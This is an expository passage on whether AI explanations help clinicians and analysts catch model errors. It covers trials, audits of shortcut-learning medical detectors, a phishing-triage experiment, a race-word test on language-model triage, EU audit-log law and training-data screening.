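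Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. The researchers randomly chose 226 of the clinicians to see heat maps as well. Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%, and it changed as follows:

| Model | Without heat maps | With heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
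| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The heat maps thus seemed to recover 2.3 of the points lost to the biased model (the figures in the table are rounded). But the 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the trial could not distinguish the benefit from zero. The heat maps could have made the damage worse or undone almost two-thirds of it. Jabbour and colleagues conclude that the heat maps did not mitigate the harm, which is a little stronger than the interval allows. A full recovery is very unlikely given these results, but a larger trial might detect a modest benefit.

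According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Such an explanation can help a clinician notice that bone is marked, but the clinician must then realise unaided that bone has no bearing on pneumonia and discount the prediction.

Two smaller studies found that the AI's verdict helped clinicians but that the explanation added little. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with both the prediction and a SmoothGrad map, but the gain from adding the map was not statistically significant.

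Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025), in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, asked ten clinicians to estimate the age of a fetus from ultrasound images. The explanations came from a prototype model and included heat maps. The clinicians' average error fell from 23.5 days to 15.7 when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 when they also saw the explanation. The second improvement was not significant. The model alone was off by 9.4 days.

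Individual clinicians varied widely around these averages. One agreed with the model's estimates 49% of the time before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Some did worse with explanations than without, and neither age nor experience predicted who would. The clinicians' confidence in their own estimates still rose slightly.

### A phishing queue with planted errors

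*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports the most informative trial with security analysts. Microsoft's agent reads emails that employees reported as suspicious and gives each a verdict with a short written rationale. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to three groups, and each analyst triaged 25 emails.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | What they saw from the agent |
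|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | Emails marked malicious first | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | Emails marked malicious first | Verdict, rationale and general accuracy |

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono had to create some. He took a malicious email, changed its verdict to "harmless" and attached the rationale from a similar harmless email. For example, a message impersonating Microsoft 365 received the rationale for a genuine Microsoft 365 message. He also checked that the rationale didn't obviously contradict the email. Every queue contained one malicious email marked harmless and one harmless email marked malicious.

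| Agent's verdict | Aware analysts who gave the same answer | Control analysts who gave the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correct | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, correct | 86% | 65% |
| Malicious, wrong | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, wrong | 46% | 17% |

Analysts who saw the agent's output missed 46% of the malicious emails that it had wrongly cleared, while the control group missed 17%. The two groups did not differ significantly on false alarms, but with only one false alarm per analyst, the trial could easily have failed to detect a real difference of ten percentage points or more.

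The aware analysts had some reason to defer to the agent. Bono had told them that its "harmless" verdicts were right about 95% of the time, which was true of their queues. By agreeing more often, they correctly judged about four more of the 19 harmless emails that the agent had cleared (21% of 19), but missed 0.29 more malicious emails on average. Analysts earned four points for recognising a malicious email and one for recognising a harmless one, so deferring raised their scores. A company might penalise missed malicious emails more heavily if a single one could let in an intruder.

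The trial cannot show how much of the harm came from the rationale, because no group saw the verdict alone. The verdict "harmless" might have misled just as many people on its own. It appeared on the main screen and the rationale in a separate file, which some analysts may never have opened. The blind group's results could at least have shown the effect of the queue's order, but Bono reports these error rates only for the other two groups.

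The borrowed rationales were plausible by design but could not have been faithful, because the agent had written them about other emails. When an agent makes its own mistake, the rationale may contain a false detail that reveals the error. The rationale may also be more convincing than a borrowed one, because it fits the email better.

In Bono's main result, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute. About 83% of this gain comes from hiding the emails that the agent marked harmless, and 17% from what the analysts learned from the agent, including its verdicts and rationales. The analysts in the trial reviewed all 25 emails, and Bono calculated afterwards how they would have done with only the flagged ones. Filtering can help this much because only about 12% of the reported emails were malicious, so an analyst who opens everything finds at most one attack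 in every eight or nine emails, while an analyst with a perfect filter would open only attacks.

The figure of 6.5 assumes such a filter. If the agent catches only 80% of malicious emails, nobody sees the other 20%. The analysts recognised 88% of those they saw, so the agent and analysts together would catch about 70%, compared with 79% for the control group. Bono found that this difference was not statistically significant and concludes that the gain in productivity does not reduce protection, but the data are too uncertain to rule out a reduction.

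Bono also argues that analysts gain little from seeing the emails marked harmless, because they tend to agree with the agent anyway. But 54% of the aware analysts caught the malicious email that the agent had cleared, and none would have caught it if it had been hidden. Bono works for Microsoft, which makes the agent. This makes his finding about missed emails more credible, since it reflects badly on the product, but the productivity figure needs confirmation from someone without a stake in it.

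### Better on average, but not at catching errors

Larger collections of studies also suggest that explanations help people little beyond the AI's verdict itself. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined experiments from many fields. Across the 7,706 participants in the relevant comparison, explanations improved performance by 0.09 standard deviations over the verdict alone, so the average person with an explanation would do better than about 54% of people who saw only the verdict. The effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the most carefully run studies, but 0.28 in those with a high risk of bias. Feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples did not differ clearly in their effects.

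The results for clinicians are just as mixed. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reviewed 13 studies, of which five found that explanations improved performance, six found no effect and two found that explanations made it worse.

Overall accuracy can improve even when people catch fewer of the network's mistakes. Suppose a doctor reads 100 films and the network is right about 90 of them. Without explanations, the doctor accepts 72 of the 90 correct verdicts and catches five of the ten wrong ones, for a total of 77 correct decisions. With explanations, the doctor accepts 81 correct verdicts but catches only three wrong ones, for a total of 84. Researchers who measured only accuracy would conclude that the explanations helped.

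*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a similar result. Written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. The gain came from participants accepting correct advice more often. They overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Explanations that reduced over-reliance

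Some explanations do lead to less over-reliance than others. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 US radiologists 20 published cases to diagnose. One group worked alone, and the others had help from the language model GPT-4 in one of three formats. The last column shows how often the radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis that came with a wrong explanation:

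| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Wrong diagnosis followed |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses, most likely first | 65% for the first | 80.0% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30.4% |

The group that saw step-by-step reasoning was the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the radiologists who worked alone and 7.2 higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues believe that the reasoning helped radiologists recognise GPT-4's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list of five. Radiologists who saw the reasoning followed wrong diagnoses as often as those who saw only a diagnosis.

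Part of the gain came from better advice, since GPT-4 was right about one more case when it wrote out its reasoning. The gain was no longer significant when the researchers looked only at cases where GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. The 30.4% figure is also based on only four wrong diagnoses.

The formats differed in what a radiologist could check. Step-by-step reasoning contains claims about the patient that the reader can compare with the scan. A list of five diagnoses gives only a short justification for each, and Spitzer and colleagues suggest that it discourages people from thinking of a sixth. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (2026) provides similar evidence. Physicians made the most false diagnoses with heat maps and did best with a box around the finding and a written report, though 32% of their diagnoses were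 still false. Each physician saw only one wrong diagnosis per type of explanation, so differences between the cases may account for much of the result.

Other favourable results depend on what the researchers counted. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, cites a study in which explanations improved clinicians' performance, defined as accepting correct recommendations and rejecting incorrect ones. This combined measure can rise without people rejecting more wrong advice, as in the example of the 100 films. The review on AI-assisted decisions in medicine mentions two studies in which clinicians trusted the AI less after reading its explanation of incorrect advice. That is encouraging, but people don't always act on their doubts. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) describes clinicians who said they were sceptical of AI advice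 but relied on it anyway.

### Other remedies for over-reliance

*Show me the evidence* (2026) divides the remedies into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that help them understand how reliable the system is. Explanations belong to the second kind. So do two measures that Dratsch suggested to the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA), which were to show users the probability of each output and to teach them how the system reaches its verdicts. Dratsch also recommended making sure that users feel accountable for their decisions. The aware analysts in the phishing trial had been told the system's general accuracy, so knowing that is evidently not enough.

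The simplest way to make people weigh the evidence is to have them commit to a judgment before they see the AI's. *AI interventions as hypothesis cues* cites evidence that this can reduce over-reliance. But according to *ContextBuddy* (2025), such techniques may lead to under-reliance, particularly among experienced security analysts who already distrust AI. The ContextBuddy tool for investigating alerts instead shows the evidence for and against each type of attack and recommends no verdict. Analysts then have no verdict to defer to, but they also lose the benefit of verdicts that are usually right.

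In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose that a person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, the decision stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. Using more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, Berger and colleagues calculated that this procedure would be 4.45 percentage points more accurate than showing people the AI's advice. In one of the datasets, adding explanations to the advice had not made dermatologists more accurate, while the independent procedure would have added three points.

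The method works because the AI was right in 77% of cases and the second person usually sided with it when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the procedure did about 12 points worse than ordinary advice. People who had already made up their minds kept a correct answer in 80% of cases when the AI contradicted it, but a second person brought in to break the tie rejected the AI's mistake only 47% of the time. The procedure therefore improves decisions overall but lets more of the AI's errors through. It also needs one person to look at every case and a second person for 22% to 49% of them, which removes much of the saving that triage is meant to provide.

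### Help in the moment and a later audit

A doctor with a patient waiting has to decide about one film, usually within minutes. The sonographers in the trial by Nicolson and colleagues spent 17 to 20 seconds on each image. An auditor investigating a complaint can take days, compare hundreds of verdicts, and look for a particular fault. The trials with clinicians and analysts tested help with immediate decisions. Their results are a good reason not to rely on the heat map next to a film at the Singapore clinic for catching the network's errors, but we can learn little from them about what an auditor could do with the same map.

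The biased model in Jabbour and colleagues' trial shows how different the two tasks are. A clinician who sees a high pneumonia score for one 84-year-old can't tell that the model gives such scores to old people in general, and three biased cases are too few to reveal the pattern. But if an auditor checked 200 patients over 80 and found that the model had predicted pneumonia for 180 of them, although only 60 had it, the counts alone would expose the fault. If the heat maps for these patients kept marking bone, that would suggest a cause, which the auditor could test by altering the films.

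People can see many cases and still miss a classifier's errors if they have no reason to question its verdicts. In the experiments in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, an AI wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. Physicians saw a series of patients in which the recovery rate was the same for both groups, yet most still judged the treatment more effective for the "sensitive" group. The same happened in a second experiment, in which the treatment had no effect on anyone. An auditor would have started by comparing the two groups' recovery rates.

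Few trials follow people long enough to show whether they learn a system's weaknesses. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice accounted for how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. Adebayo and colleagues came closest to testing an audit, by having participants judge a dog classifier as a whole instead of its individual verdicts. A comparable hospital trial would give radiologists a few days to check several hundred of a detector's verdicts for signs of a suspected shortcut, and would show the explanations to only half of the radiologists.

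## Audits of systems in use and the records they need

Several research teams have checked whether detectors that scored well based their verdicts on unsound reasons. These teams had far more time and data than a clinician has for one patient. Developers seldom share their products, so most of the teams trained their own copies of the detectors. One team also examined two skin-cancer apps that anyone could download.

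### COVID-19 detectors that read the markings on the film

In 2020 many researchers published networks that seemed to detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) questioned the training data. Many developers had taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and those of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the label.

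The auditors rebuilt such detectors from the same kind of public data, so they had the weights, the training X-rays and X-rays from other hospitals. The 408 X-rays of infected patients came mostly from figures in scientific papers and from websites, while the 112,120 X-rays of uninfected patients came from a single US hospital.

The audit's measure of performance was the AUC, the chance that a detector gives a random infected patient's film a higher score than a random uninfected patient's. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. DeGrave's dissertation, *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (2024), which contains a fuller version of the audit, reports an AUC of 0.992 on new films from the same collections and 0.76 on films from Spanish hospitals. The detector therefore lost about half of its advantage over guessing on the Spanish films.

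This drop revealed the fault before anyone had looked at an explanation, but it could have had another cause. For example, some of the Spanish patients might have had a positive laboratory test but healthy-looking lungs. The drop remained when the auditors counted patients as infected only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the film, and it also remained with nine other network designs.

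The auditors then used heat maps to find out what the detector relied on. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but others highlighted the image corners or the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. An image generator that turned "infected" films into "uninfected" ones, and the reverse, changed the lungs but also the letters and the borders. To test these suspects, the auditors edited real films and ran the detector again. Converted from the log odds that they report, the scores were:

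| Film | Edit | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uninfected patient | Letters from an infected patient's film | About 1 in a million | 50% |
| Infected patient | Letters from an uninfected patient's film | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Uninfected patient | Shoulders moved to the top corners | About 1 in 76,000 | 0.8% |

At a threshold of 50%, only the first edit would have brought the verdict close to changing. As a control, the auditors swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size, and only about four raised the uninfected patient's score as much as the letters did. Across 20 randomly chosen films, swapping letters also had a larger effect than swapping random patches.

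The auditors cropped the edges off all the films to remove the letters and trained the detector again. It did no better at other hospitals, probably because it switched to other shortcuts. Training it on infected and uninfected patients from the same hospitals and the same period worked better. The AUC was then 0.79 on new films from those hospitals and 0.80 elsewhere, so the developers' own test no longer overstated how well the detector worked at other hospitals.

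A good result at other hospitals would not have shown that the original detector relied on signs of disease. In both the American and the Spanish data, men were infected more often than women, and networks could tell a patient's sex from a film almost perfectly. A detector that used sex as a shortcut would therefore have kept part of its accuracy at another hospital. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably conclude that only a minority of the performance came from signs of disease, but they did not measure how much the detector relied on sex.

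Some of the original developers had also drawn heat maps, for one to three films each, and reported no shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues had reason to suspect shortcuts from the outside data, looked at many more films, and edited films to test what they saw. The heat maps helped them narrow down the possible shortcuts, but most of the proof came from the outside data and the edited films.

### A hip-fracture detector tested on matched patients

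Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Learning Predicts Hip Fracture using Confounding Patient and Healthcare Variables*, found a similar fault without using heat maps or another hospital's X-rays. They had trained the detector on 17,587 hip X-rays and had records of each patient's age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. They also had records of how the hospital took each X-ray, including the scanner, the department and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority.

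The detector had an AUC of 0.78. Similar models could predict all of these recorded facts from the film better than chance, and they identified the scanner model perfectly. The detector may therefore have relied on the scanner model, though a network can encode information that it doesn't use.

To find out whether such facts mattered, the researchers tested the same detector on a different set of films. For each of the 207 test films with a fracture, they looked for a film without one from a similar patient, taken in similar circumstances. Suppose a detector relies only on which scanner took the film, and most films with fractures come from the emergency department's scanner. The detector does well on ordinary films, but if the films with and without fractures come from the same scanner, it gives them all the same score and does no better than chance.

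| How the researchers chose the films without a fracture | AUC |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Similar age and sex | 0.76 |
| Similar in all recorded patient facts | 0.67 |
| Similar in patient facts and in how the hospital took the film | 0.52 |

In the last test the detector did no better than guessing. The researchers matched all the hospital facts together, so nobody can tell from this result how much was due to the scanner, which is the most obvious explanation, and how much to the department or the priority mark.

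Matching might make any detector look bad if it left only difficult films. To check this, Badgeley and colleagues repeated the test with another team's detector, from Adelaide, which had an AUC of 0.99 on both random and matched films. That test was less demanding because they had fewer facts to match. The Badgeley team's own detector was also fairly crude. A network trained on everyday pictures turned each film into 2,048 numbers, and the team fitted only a weighted sum of those numbers to hip X-rays. A network trained on fractures from the start might have learned more about bones.

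A detector's hidden reason for a verdict can cause harm even when it predicts fractures well, because a doctor who doesn't know the detector used it may count the same evidence twice. Suppose 3% of patients have a fracture and a recent fall triples the odds, which raises the probability to 8.5%. If the detector's score already reflects the fall and the doctor triples the odds again, the doctor's estimate rises to 22%.

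### Skin-cancer apps unpacked from the phone

In *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues (2023) relied more on explanations to audit five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless spots that look like it. Two of the five were smartphone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. DeGrave describes how the team extracted the networks from the apps' Android installation files, then checked on 1,000 images that their copies behaved almost exactly like the originals. This gave them the weights of products in public use, but not the training data. Several other developers declined to share their weights.

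None of the five classifiers performed satisfactorily on 282 outside images, which they could not have seen in training, and the scores did not show why.

To find the reasons, the team trained image generators to redraw each picture so that a classifier would find it more benign or more malignant. Two dermatologists, independently and blind, compared thousands of these altered images and noted what differed. Most of the classifiers associated darker pigment in the spot with melanoma, as dermatologists do. The exception, ModelDerm, did the opposite on pictures taken through a dermatoscope (a magnifying instrument), a type of picture it had never trained on.

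Several classifiers also responded to the skin around the spot, including its hair, brown marks and pink tint. The tint often covered the whole image, as a change of lamp or camera setting would, so a heat map was unlikely to reveal its effect. The team tested the effect of tint by recolouring all 20,260 dermatoscope images in one collection. Pinker images got lower malignancy scores from DeepDerm, an academic classifier, and higher ones from Scanoma. Both shifts matched the dermatologists' notes. The largest average change was 0.17, for DeepDerm, so a different lamp could change the verdict on a borderline spot.

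Colour was the only attribute the team could check in this way. The other findings depend on what the generators could produce and what the dermatologists noticed. The generators may have had trouble changing the size of a spot, for example, and the two dermatologists recorded the same attribute at different rates. The audit also doesn't show how many app users got a wrong verdict.

### Changing one word in an emergency case

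An auditor who already suspects a feature can skip the search and change only that feature. DeGrave mentions researchers who tested a certified skin-cancer system on real skin before and after marking the skin with the violet ink that surgeons use. They found that the system relied partly on the ink.

Wang, Wang and Yang (*Disparity Laundering*, 2026) applied the same idea to text. For each of 120 real emergency cases, they wrote versions that differed only in the word for the patient's race. Teams of five copies of a language model then rated each case from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each copy first answered alone, then spent two rounds reading some of the others' answers and revising its own. A last step combined the five answers into one decision. The researchers tested five language models in four team arrangements and ran each combination three times, for 60 runs in total.

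When the copies answered alone, changing "White" to "Black" moved the rating by at least one level in 6% to 11% of comparisons, depending on the model. Of these changes, 462 rated the Black patient as more urgent and 112 rated the White patient as more urgent, whereas random changes would have split about evenly. The teams also rated Black patients as more urgent overall in 57 of the 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three. For each model and arrangement, the average difference was between 0.02 and 0.07 levels. A difference of 0.07 is equivalent to rating seven in every 100 Black patients one level more urgent than otherwise identical White patients.

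Two common checks, comparing accuracy by race and reading the models' written reasons, would have missed this. Measured against the hospital's own ratings, the models were about equally accurate for Black and White patients. In a repeat of the experiment with two of the models, they wrote 1,983 rationales in cases where the two versions led to different decisions, and none mentioned race. Instructing the last step to be fair, or hiding the patient's race from it, barely changed the gap, because the earlier ratings already reflected race.

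The test doesn't require access to the model's weights or training data. Because the auditor changes only one word in the case, the test can also show that the word caused a change in the rating, although a language model has to be run repeatedly to establish this. The test doesn't show why the word mattered or which rating was right, and it misses any effect of race when the model infers race from other details. Wang and colleagues tested research set-ups on cases from one source, so their results are not evidence about any particular hospital's triage tool. But a hospital that keeps records of its cases could run the same test on its own system.

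### Testing outcomes instead of explaining verdicts

Some critics think hospitals should test how well a system performs instead of asking for explanations of its verdicts. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) that current explanation methods cannot justify a verdict on an individual patient, and that rigorous validation, including at other hospitals, is a more direct way to make AI safe. Doctors already use some drugs on this basis, such as paracetamol, which they prescribe because it works, although scientists only partly understand how.

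In the position paper *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), including Ghassemi, argue much as Rudin does that any explanation of a true black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They want qualified experts to check predictions against established knowledge and real outcomes under agreed protocols. People could then rely on a system because of its record, without having to feel that they understand it. They accept that explanation tools are useful for debugging.

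The audits give this view considerable support. Researchers found the fault in the COVID-19 detectors by testing them on films from other hospitals, and the fault in the hip-fracture detector by testing it on well-chosen films. In both cases, they compared verdicts with known diagnoses and did not need an explanation to see that something was wrong.

But a detector can also pass outcome tests that it should fail. A shortcut such as the patient's sex may work at the second hospital too, and a detector can be equally accurate for two groups while treating them unequally. Rare failures are even harder to detect. Suppose a detector finds 95% of breast cancers until a software update makes it miss every cancer in women with a certain implant, who account for 1% of cases. Its sensitivity falls to about 94%. An auditor would need about 1,900 cancers to distinguish that from 95% with reasonable confidence.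 At six cancers per 1,000 women, this means screening more than 300,000 women.

An auditor who suspected the implant could check the women who have it separately and would need far fewer cases. The auditor first needs a reason to suspect it, such as a heat map, a complaint or a doctor's hunch. Explanations are useful for this even if they are often wrong, as long as someone tests the suspicions they raise.

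Outcome testing also requires someone to learn the outcome. This is a serious problem in triage, where a verdict can determine whether anyone looks at the case again.

### What a breast-screening programme has to keep

Some European programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram independently, although the great majority show no cancer. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian study that applied a commercial AI system to 30,724 past examinations. Using the AI's scores to decide which examinations needed a radiologist could have cut human reading by about 70%, but it would also have missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found.

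The researchers could count these misses because radiologists had already read the examinations. A programme that leaves the low-risk mammograms unread, as Vara's certification now permits, has no radiologist's reading to compare with the network's verdict. A missed cancer is then found when the woman notices a lump or at a later screening, perhaps after two years. Re-reading a small random sample would find few of these cancers, as in the earlier chest X-ray example.

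The programme therefore has to connect later cancers with old verdicts, and for that it needs six kinds of record:

| Record | In breast screening | What an auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The images as the AI received them, with the machine and its settings | Run the case again, or edit it and compare the scores |
| Model version | The weights and processing software in service that day | Examine the network that produced the verdict, not its successor |
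| Threshold | The score above which a radiologist reads the images | Tell a change in the score from a change in the cut-off |
| Output | The score, and any heat map or text that the software displayed | Confirm that the second run matches the first |
| Human action | Who opened the case, when, what they decided and whether they had seen the score | Separate the AI's misses from those of the staff |
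| Outcome | A later cancer, a biopsy result or a clear screening | Find the misses and calculate how common they are |

Suppose the AI gives a woman's mammogram a score of 0.03, below the 0.05 threshold for sending it to a radiologist, so nobody reads the images. Twenty months later, her doctor finds a cancer. By then the vendor has updated the network, and the new version gives the same images a score of 0.08. An auditor with only the new version would wrongly conclude that the programme had broken its own rule by not sending the images to a radiologist. With the old version, the auditor can reproduce the 0.03. Radiologists can then check whether the tumour was visible in the images.

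The same records can show a pattern across many women. Suppose the programme finds 12 such cancers, and nine of them come from a mammography machine that takes 20% of the programme's images. Two or three would be expected, and nine or more would occur by chance only about six times in 100,000. The auditor then has reason to suspect the machine and can compare similar women from different machines, as Badgeley and colleagues did with hip X-rays. The auditor also needs records of the women who stayed healthy to know that the machine took only 20% of the images.

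The records needed for an audit usually belong to different organisations. The vendor has the weights, the screening centre has the images, and a cancer registry may be the first to learn the outcome. If the vendor deletes an old version, nobody can rerun it to check its verdicts, so the purchase contract should specify how long the vendor must keep it. *Beyond the algorithm* (Agyei, 2026) uses the term "accountability vacuum" for unclear responsibility over monitoring and correcting clinical AI. It proposes a framework that assigns these duties over a system's whole life, including investigating incidents and informing patients.

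A security company needs much the same records to audit a malware detector. It has to keep the file, the detector's version and threshold, and the score, and to record whether an analyst released the file from quarantine and whether anyone later traced an infection to it.

### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act will require some of this record-keeping for systems it classes as high-risk. These include systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency patient triage, and AI in products that need outside certification under certain other EU laws, as many medical devices do. Annex III does not list ordinary malware scanners or phishing filters.

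A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its life. The provider must supply instructions that describe the system's accuracy, its known risks and how to collect and interpret the logs. Providers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other laws set a different period. That minimum is too short for breast screening, where a missed cancer may take two years to appear.

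The Act is also vague about what a log must contain. It specifies minimum contents for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, but for other systems it mainly states what logs are for, such as identifying risks and monitoring operation. A hospital's log might satisfy this wording without recording what the radiologist did or what happened to the patient.

As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III, such as emergency triage, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products.

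Article 86 of the Act also gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that rest on the output of a system listed in Annex III and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask the organisation that used the system what role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. A patient whom an emergency triage system ranked too low could use this right, but a patient whose chest X-ray a network wrongly cleared might not be able to if the network is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Article 86 does not mention heat maps or any other technical method, and a hospital could answer much of a request from its records of the score, the threshold and the nurse's decision.

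The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law, already gives people a related right to demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a decision with such effects rests solely on automated processing. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in February 2025, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing ten euros a month because of an automated credit assessment.

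The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a plausible explanation that did not match the real procedure nor a complex formula would be enough. The court suggested it might be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed their result, a form of altered-case explanation. A company that claims a trade secret must show the information to the court or the data protection authority, which then decides how much the person may see.

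It is unclear how far this ruling extends to medicine. A decision that a radiologist makes after reading the images does not rest solely on automated processing. Mammograms that an AI clears and nobody reads are much closer to the credit case. If a woman asked two years later what would have changed her verdict, a screening programme that works this way would need her images and the version of the network that scored them to work out the answer.

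## How training data are screened and documented

The audits described so far began with a finished detector. Developers can also look for shortcuts earlier by screening the data, which means checking, correcting, excluding and documenting training cases before a model learns from them. Screening may make a later audit easier. For example, if no film in the training data has a hospital tag, the detector cannot have learned from those data to associate tags with disease. An auditor with proof that the tags were absent can rule out that learned association without examining the model's internals.

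### The exclusion argument

The two-input detector shows why this works. It computes z = w₁ × tag + w₂ × shadow and turns z into a score. In ordinary training, each film changes the tag's weight, w₁, in proportion to

(label − score) × tag

where the label is 1 for a diseased film and 0 for a healthy one. A tagged, diseased film that scores 0.5 pushes the weight up, because (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5. If the tag is 0 on every film, every change is zero and the weight never learns anything from the data.

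Excluding tagged films from training rules out a learned link between tags and disease, but a tag may still affect the detector's score, because in a deep network the weights that process the corner of a film also process shoulders and borders. The effect may be small, as the effect of lens artefacts was in the ICON test for the skin-cancer network trained without them.

The developer also has to know about the feature to search for it, and other features that carry the same information must be absent too. If the developer covers each tag with a black box, the box appears on 90% of the diseased films and 5% of the healthy ones, so it is as good a shortcut as the tag was. Even if the developer removes the tags without leaving a mark, the contrast of the images from that hospital's machine may still identify its patients.

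Pretraining adds a further difficulty, because many developers start with a network already trained on another, usually larger, dataset and then adjust it with their own cases. Screening those cases doesn't show what the network learned from the first dataset. This hardly matters for metal tags if the first dataset was photographs of animals and furniture. But a phishing detector built on a language model has probably learned from a large part of the web, and no one can show that a given phrase was missing from that data. The exclusion argument is therefore strongest for networks trained from scratch on data that someone has searched.

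### Copies of the same case

Screening usually starts with a check for duplicates. If near-copies of a case end up in both the training set and the test set, which is called leakage, a detector can score well by recognising the case.

In *When "Benign" Is Unverified*, Chudasama, Palmieri and colleagues (2026) looked for leaks in CIC-MalMem-2022, a public collection of 58,596 records of the memory contents of Windows computers. Half of the records are labelled "malware", and other researchers had reported 99.97% accuracy on the collection. The malware records come from only 2,887 programs, typically ten records each. With an ordinary random split into five parts, 99.9% of the malware records in the test set came from programs that also had records in the training set.

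The researchers then kept all records of a program, and later all records of a malware family, on the same side of the split. The AUC stayed at 0.9998 or higher, so the leak did not explain why the task was easy. The average number of shared code libraries that each running program had loaded gave an AUC of 0.997 by itself. The harmless records seem to come from busier computers, so a detector could do almost perfectly by recognising which computer a record came from. About 98% of the harmless records listed either 392 or 395 background services, while 93% of the malware records listed exactly 389.

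Removing the leak could not expose this shortcut, because the shortcut was in both the training and test data of every split. The researchers could not check the harmless records for leaks, because those records don't identify the computer they came from.

Developers working with medical images have to keep each patient's images together. Selby, González Solares and colleagues (2025), in *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*, did this by keeping one randomly chosen film per patient. This and their other criteria reduced 65,149 films to 21,862.

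### Estimating which labels are wrong

Radiologists make errors in an estimated 3% to 5% of their daily work and disagree with each other on nearly 25% of cases in some tasks, according to figures cited by Chaudhry, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026) in *Adaptive Label Error Detection*. Having experts re-read every film is expensive, so developers use a model to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong.

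A popular method comes from Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*. A program divides the data into four parts, trains a model on three of them and applies it to the fourth, and repeats this until every film has a probability from a model that never trained on it. For each class j, it then calculates a threshold:

tⱼ = average probability of class j among the cases labelled j

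A film probably belongs to class j if its probability for j reaches tⱼ. If it reaches more than one threshold, the program picks the class with the highest probability. Here is an invented example with eight films:

| Film | Label | Probability of disease | Probability of no disease | Probable class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Disease | 0.72 | 0.28 | Disease |
| B | Disease | 0.60 | 0.40 | Disease |
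| C | Disease | 0.46 | 0.54 | Disease |
| D | Disease | 0.02 | 0.98 | Healthy |
| E | Healthy | 0.02 | 0.98 | Healthy |
| F | Healthy | 0.04 | 0.96 | Healthy |
| G | Healthy | 0.06 | 0.94 | Healthy |
| H | Healthy | 0.48 | 0.52 | Disease |

The thresholds are 0.45 for disease and 0.85 for healthy, so the labels of D and H are suspicious. A program that picked the more likely class would have flagged C and missed H. The separate thresholds correct for a model that generally assigns lower probabilities to one class, which is common when disease is rare.

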